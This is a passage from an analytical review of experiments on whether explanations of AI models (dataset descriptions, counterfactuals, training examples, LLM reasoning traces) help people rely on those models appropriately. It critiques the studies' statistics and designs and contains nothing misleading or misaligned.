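Decision accuracy is closer to what a lender cares about, but it can rise for the wrong reason. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications and sees the model's recommendation for each. Without explanations, he follows 75% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the incorrect ones. Persuasive explanations raise these figures to 95% and 90%. In the table, the first number in each sum counts the correct recommendations he follows, and the second counts the incorrect ones he rejects.

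| Correct decisions out of 100 | Model right 80 times | Model right 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 60 + 10 = 70 | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| With the explanation | 76 + 2 = 78 | 57 + 4 = 61 |

The officer's trust rises by the same amount in both columns, but his decisions improve only with the better model. Even with that model, the explanation reduces the number of mistakes he catches from 10 of 20 to 2. At these rates, the explanation makes his decisions worse whenever the model is right less than two thirds of the time. Higher trust is therefore an improvement only if people had trusted the model too little, and a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust.

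Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people do both more often helps whatever the model's accuracy. The related term "appropriate trust" is less settled. Some researchers define it by a system's performance and others by people's beliefs about its trustworthiness (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*).

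### Results from 2021

Two well-known papers from 2021 showed that these measures can give conflicting results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

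Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not those recommendations were correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites this result along with an earlier finding that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

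### Reactions to dataset descriptions

Anik and Bunt tested their question-and-answer descriptions on 27 people, who each read about four imagined systems and their training data. The descriptions of two systems, one that advises on bail and one that recognises facial expressions, contained warning signs such as small samples, known errors and unbalanced demographics. The data looked fairly balanced for the other two, which recommend university admissions and identify speakers by voice. The table gives the participants' median ratings.

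| Rating | Scale | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6 to 42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4 to 28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| How well the description conveyed the data | 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |

The first three differences were statistically reliable. Participants trusted the systems with worse data less, which is more encouraging than if their trust had risen equally for every system. In interviews, 22 people said the contents of the descriptions affected their trust. The other five trusted the systems more just because someone had provided a description. Eighteen people found the demographic figures most influential, and two of the machine learning experts said they would look for their own group in them.

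However, the experiment can't show that the descriptions caused the difference in trust. The same two systems had flawed data for every participant, so people may have trusted the bail program less because bail decisions are more serious. Showing half of the participants a bail program with balanced data would have separated the two causes. No group rated the systems without a description either, so the median of 26.5 could be lower or higher than it would have been with no explanation. It is still above 24, the middle of the scale, although the researchers deliberately included obvious faults. Anik and Bunt acknowledge that they relied on self-reports about hypothetical systems that had no effect on the participants.

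In a 2024 experiment, Anik and Bunt asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after reading the same information about its training data, either as a story or in the question-and-answer format. According to Anik's own summary, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, people who read the story connected several problems and reasoned about the system as a whole. Those who used the questions made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but they looked up only what they already suspected. With that format, Ana might open the question about borrowers' debts and never learn about their postcodes.

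Written critiques are better evidence than ratings that an explanation is useful, because others can check whether a criticism is accurate. But a criticism that is accurate about the data may still be wrong about the model.

In a third experiment, reported in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) varied how much detail 32 people received. More detailed descriptions increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them despite the extra mental effort. Revealing the details in stages did not reduce this effort, but it made people feel they were learning more. Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should favor detailed descriptions. The participants' preference is a good reason to offer them, but the higher trust is harder to interpret because people may have been responding to the amount of information rather than its content.

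### Improving a model by editing its data

In the EXMOS experiment, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave healthcare workers 15 minutes to make a diabetes model more accurate by editing its training data, for example by removing a feature or a group of patients. The model was 80% accurate at the start. Each worker was randomly assigned a dashboard that explained the data, the model or both.

| Dashboard | People | Reported share who improved the model |
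|---|---|---|
| Data and model | 18 | 88.8% |
| Data only | 25 | 59.25% |
| Model only | 27 | 40% |

The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The three groups also did not differ reliably in their reported trust and understanding or in their scores on a test of understanding. People given both kinds of explanation reported a heavier workload. If Bhattacharya and colleagues had used only questionnaires about trust and understanding, they would have found no advantage for any dashboard.

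The percentages in the table don't match the group sizes. The table gives 59.25% for the 25 people who saw only data explanations, but no whole number out of 25 makes that percentage, while 16 out of 27 does. It gives 40% for the 27 people who saw only model explanations, which is 10 out of 25 and can't be a share of 27. The researchers may have divided by the wrong group's size, in which case the true shares are 64% with data only and 37% with the model only. Or they may have swapped the two percentages, in which case the people with model explanations did better. The reported test statistics favour the first possibility, because they indicate higher accuracy in the data-only group.

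The comparison between the combined dashboard and the data-only one has a similar problem. Bhattacharya and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004, the probability of a difference at least this large if the dashboards had no real effect, but their test statistic and group sizes imply about 0.04. For another comparison of the same two groups, they report an almost identical statistic with a p-value of 0.03. Because they made three comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0167, which 0.04 would not meet. The advantage of the combined dashboard over the model-only one holds either way.

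Dropouts could also have affected the result. The researchers recruited 92 workers and excluded 22 who had not completed the tasks or the questionnaire. If the 92 were split evenly at random, the combined group lost 12 or 13 people, and the other two lost about 6 and 4. Workers who found the fuller dashboard overwhelming may have given up, leaving a more capable or patient group of 18. If 13 dropouts are counted as failures, the combined group's success rate falls from 16 out of 18 to 16 out of 31, or about half. The data-only group's rate would also be about half on the same assumptions.

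The measure of success was also generous, because workers could try many edits and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the test patients. Some edits will raise accuracy on those patients by luck. Testing each final model on new patients would have shown how many of the improvements were real.

Interviews with 30 other healthcare workers suggest why explanations of the data might help with this task. Sixteen said explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. Many relied on their own medical knowledge to decide which features mattered, so a list of SHAP scores added little. One worker saw that accuracy had risen after an edit but couldn't tell why. Fourteen said explanations of the data helped them understand what had changed.

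But explanations of data naturally have an advantage when the task is editing data. A nurse's task is treating patients, and 13 of the 30 participants thought information about data problems mattered more to medical researchers than to healthcare workers. Eleven wanted explanations of predictions for individual patients.

### What developers want from training examples

Much less evidence exists on whether training data attribution helps people. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten practitioners and found that such explanations were not well known and therefore not used. Developers said that training data quality often mattered most for a model's performance, but they relied mainly on their own experience to choose and clean the data.

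A longer account, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describes ten interviews from the summer of 2023 in fields such as healthcare, recruitment and self-driving cars. People who only used a model generally had little interest in its training data, or no time to examine it. Developers were more interested, because faulty data caused many of their models' errors. But even developers made limited use of explanations, and those who used them mostly ran standard feature attribution software. One developer also used explanations to win customers' support for a system, for which an explanation only needs to be persuasive.

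The researchers then surveyed 31 people who develop models. Participants imagined working at a company building a bird recognition app and at another building a credit scoring app. In each scenario, they saw an error and training examples relevant to it. They could choose how many examples to see, from one to ten, and how the program ranked them, for instance by the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight.

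| Choice | Share of the 61 responses |
|---|---|
| Ten examples | 64% |
| One or two examples | 0% |
| Rank by the effect of extra weight | 39% |
| Rank by the effect of removal | 38% |
| Rank by the effect of a new label | 23% |

No participant chose to see only one example, and the only statistically reliable preference was for ten. Ten was the maximum, so some participants might have wanted more. Participants said that a group of examples gives a better overview of an error and helps them check their own theory of its cause. Someone who suspects a wrong label wants to know what would happen if it changed, while someone who suspects a gap in the data wants to add examples. Leave-one-out effects don't directly show what either change would do.

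The survey measured preferences and didn't test whether seeing training examples helped people correct errors faster or more reliably. Ten examples would also add little if the top-ranked ones were near-duplicates.

### Counterfactuals for house prices

Researchers have proposed many ways to compute counterfactuals but have seldom tested the results on people. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 7% of papers introducing such a method test it with users. In their own experiment, which had 236 participants and a control group, they measured behaviour instead of asking people how much they trusted the model.

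Participants estimated house prices from ten features, such as floor area and energy efficiency. In the first part, they also saw a model's prediction. One group received no explanation, another received feature importance scores, and the other two received counterfactuals, which show how features would have to change for the model's prediction to pass a chosen threshold. A point counterfactual gives one value for each changed feature, such as a floor area of 120 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values that would have this effect, such as 110 to 135 square metres.

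Only the people given intervals estimated prices significantly better than the control group. The estimated benefit of point counterfactuals was three quarters that of intervals and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the types of explanation with each other, so their claim that intervals are clearly superior is too strong.

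In the second part, participants saw only the features of a house and guessed both its price and the model's prediction. None of the explanations improved either guess. Participants shown intervals had made better estimates while they could see the explanations, but they had not learned to predict the model's output without them.

In the third part, participants chose whether to submit the model's estimate or their own. People who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than the control group. That was usually sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own estimates. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because most people in every group then chose the model. Röber and colleagues treat choosing the model as a sign of trust, but whether that choice improves estimates depends on the model's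 accuracy.

### Reasoning from language models

People who ask a language model a difficult question often can't check the answer, so they may use the accompanying explanation to decide whether to believe it. Palod and colleagues recreated this situation with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished secondary school and knew the basic science, but most could not solve the problems on their own. Participants in five groups of 25 judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. They earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

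The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering. The third saw a summary of this trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
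|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, depends on both how often the model is right and how people judge its answers. If nine in ten answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would give false trust of about 9% when people saw only the answer and 7% when they saw the trace.

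Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The table only partly supports this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the traces seem to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion somewhat better, since it increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but it also increased acceptance of right answers by about 14.

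Only the two-sided explanation and, to a lesser extent, the summaries moved both rates in the desired direction. The two-sided explanation's result is promising but uncertain, because its 7.3-percentage-point reduction in the acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace, even though the argument came from a model that had not produced the answer. Participants judged the answer correctly 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% of the time when they found it unhelpful, perhaps because a confusing trace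 made them suspicious and most of those answers were wrong.

### Accurate information that wins unearned trust

The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment trusted a discriminatory bail model because its explanation hid the role of race. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, obtained a similar result using only accurate information. "Trust junk" is material in an explanation that increases trust without helping people assess the model.

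The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate because most candidates passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

The researchers randomly divided 83 people into three groups, and each person reviewed eight candidates. The first group saw a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. The second also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's position in the training data and profiles of three similar past candidates. These profiles showed whether the past candidates had actually passed, not what the model would have predicted for them, which made the discrimination harder to notice.

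| Measure | Least information | With accuracy statistics | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Fairness towards different races, 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their mistakes were also more likely to come from following the model. In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned problems with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ reliably between the groups.

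Much of the extra material came from the training data. The charts resembled part of a dataset description, and the similar candidates resembled an explanation by training examples, although the researchers chose them by similarity instead of influence. Data-centric explanations are therefore no safer than other kinds if someone selects the wrong facts. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the 2026 experiment on dataset descriptions, in which people who received more detail reported more trust. People in both experiments may have taken the amount of information as a sign of quality.

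Correll and colleagues deliberately chose unhelpful facts, so their experiment doesn't show that detail always misleads. One counterfactual would have exposed the model's reliance on race, since changing a Black man's recorded race would have changed his prediction from fail to pass. The accuracy of always predicting a pass would also have been more informative than all the charts, because it would have shown that the model was less accurate than that simple rule.

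### Police officers and a biased system

Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether professional experience protects people from unearned trust in AI. They used a simulated system that predicts where crimes will occur, a technology known for sending police back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The participants, 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without experience of such systems, chose between possible crime hotspots on a map. They had notes from a police investigation and the AI's recommendation, which came either without an explanation or with one in text, pictures or both.

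Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the officers' stated trust but did not improve their decisions. No format helped officers or lay people trust the system appropriately, and participants often favoured information that confirmed what they already believed. The explanations listed the factors behind each recommendation with percentages, much like a feature attribution. But the researchers wrote them from a template, so the experiment tested how people respond to this type of explanation, not whether a faithful account of a real system would have helped.

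The result for the officers is also weak evidence because there were only 12 of them. Dividing them evenly among four conditions leaves three in each. Even if all three officers with one format had chosen correctly and all three with another had chosen wrongly, a standard test that counts each officer once would not have found a significant difference.

### Group sizes and missing controls

Several of the other experiments could also have missed large effects. Suppose half the people without an explanation succeed at a task. With 25 people in each group, an explanation would have to raise the success rate to about 87% for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 59 in each group, as in an even split of the house price experiment, the rate would still have to rise to about 75%. Recording several decisions from each person helps only somewhat, because one person's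 decisions tend to be alike. So the lack of a significant difference in trust or understanding between the three EXMOS dashboards doesn't show that they were equally good.

Neither Anik and Bunt's first experiment nor EXMOS included a group that received no explanation. The researchers justified this by citing earlier studies in which people responded well to having explanations. But if people respond well to almost any explanation, a control group is even more necessary. Another group could receive an explanation with no useful content, like a placebo in a medical trial, since Correll and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations can also persuade people. Without these comparisons, researchers can't tell whether people benefited from the facts in an explanation or merely liked receiving one.

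None of these experiments involved people in Ana's position. The participants judged imagined systems, other people's applications or exam answers, and at most a small bonus depended on their choices. Ana has to decide whether to contest her refusal and what to change before she applies again. An experiment could test whether explanations help with these decisions by giving volunteers a refusal from a loan model, with an error planted in some of their files. Each volunteer would randomly receive a dataset description, a counterfactual, both or neither. The researchers could count how many people found the errors, how many contested a refusal when their file had no error, and how many chose a change that would have got them the loan.
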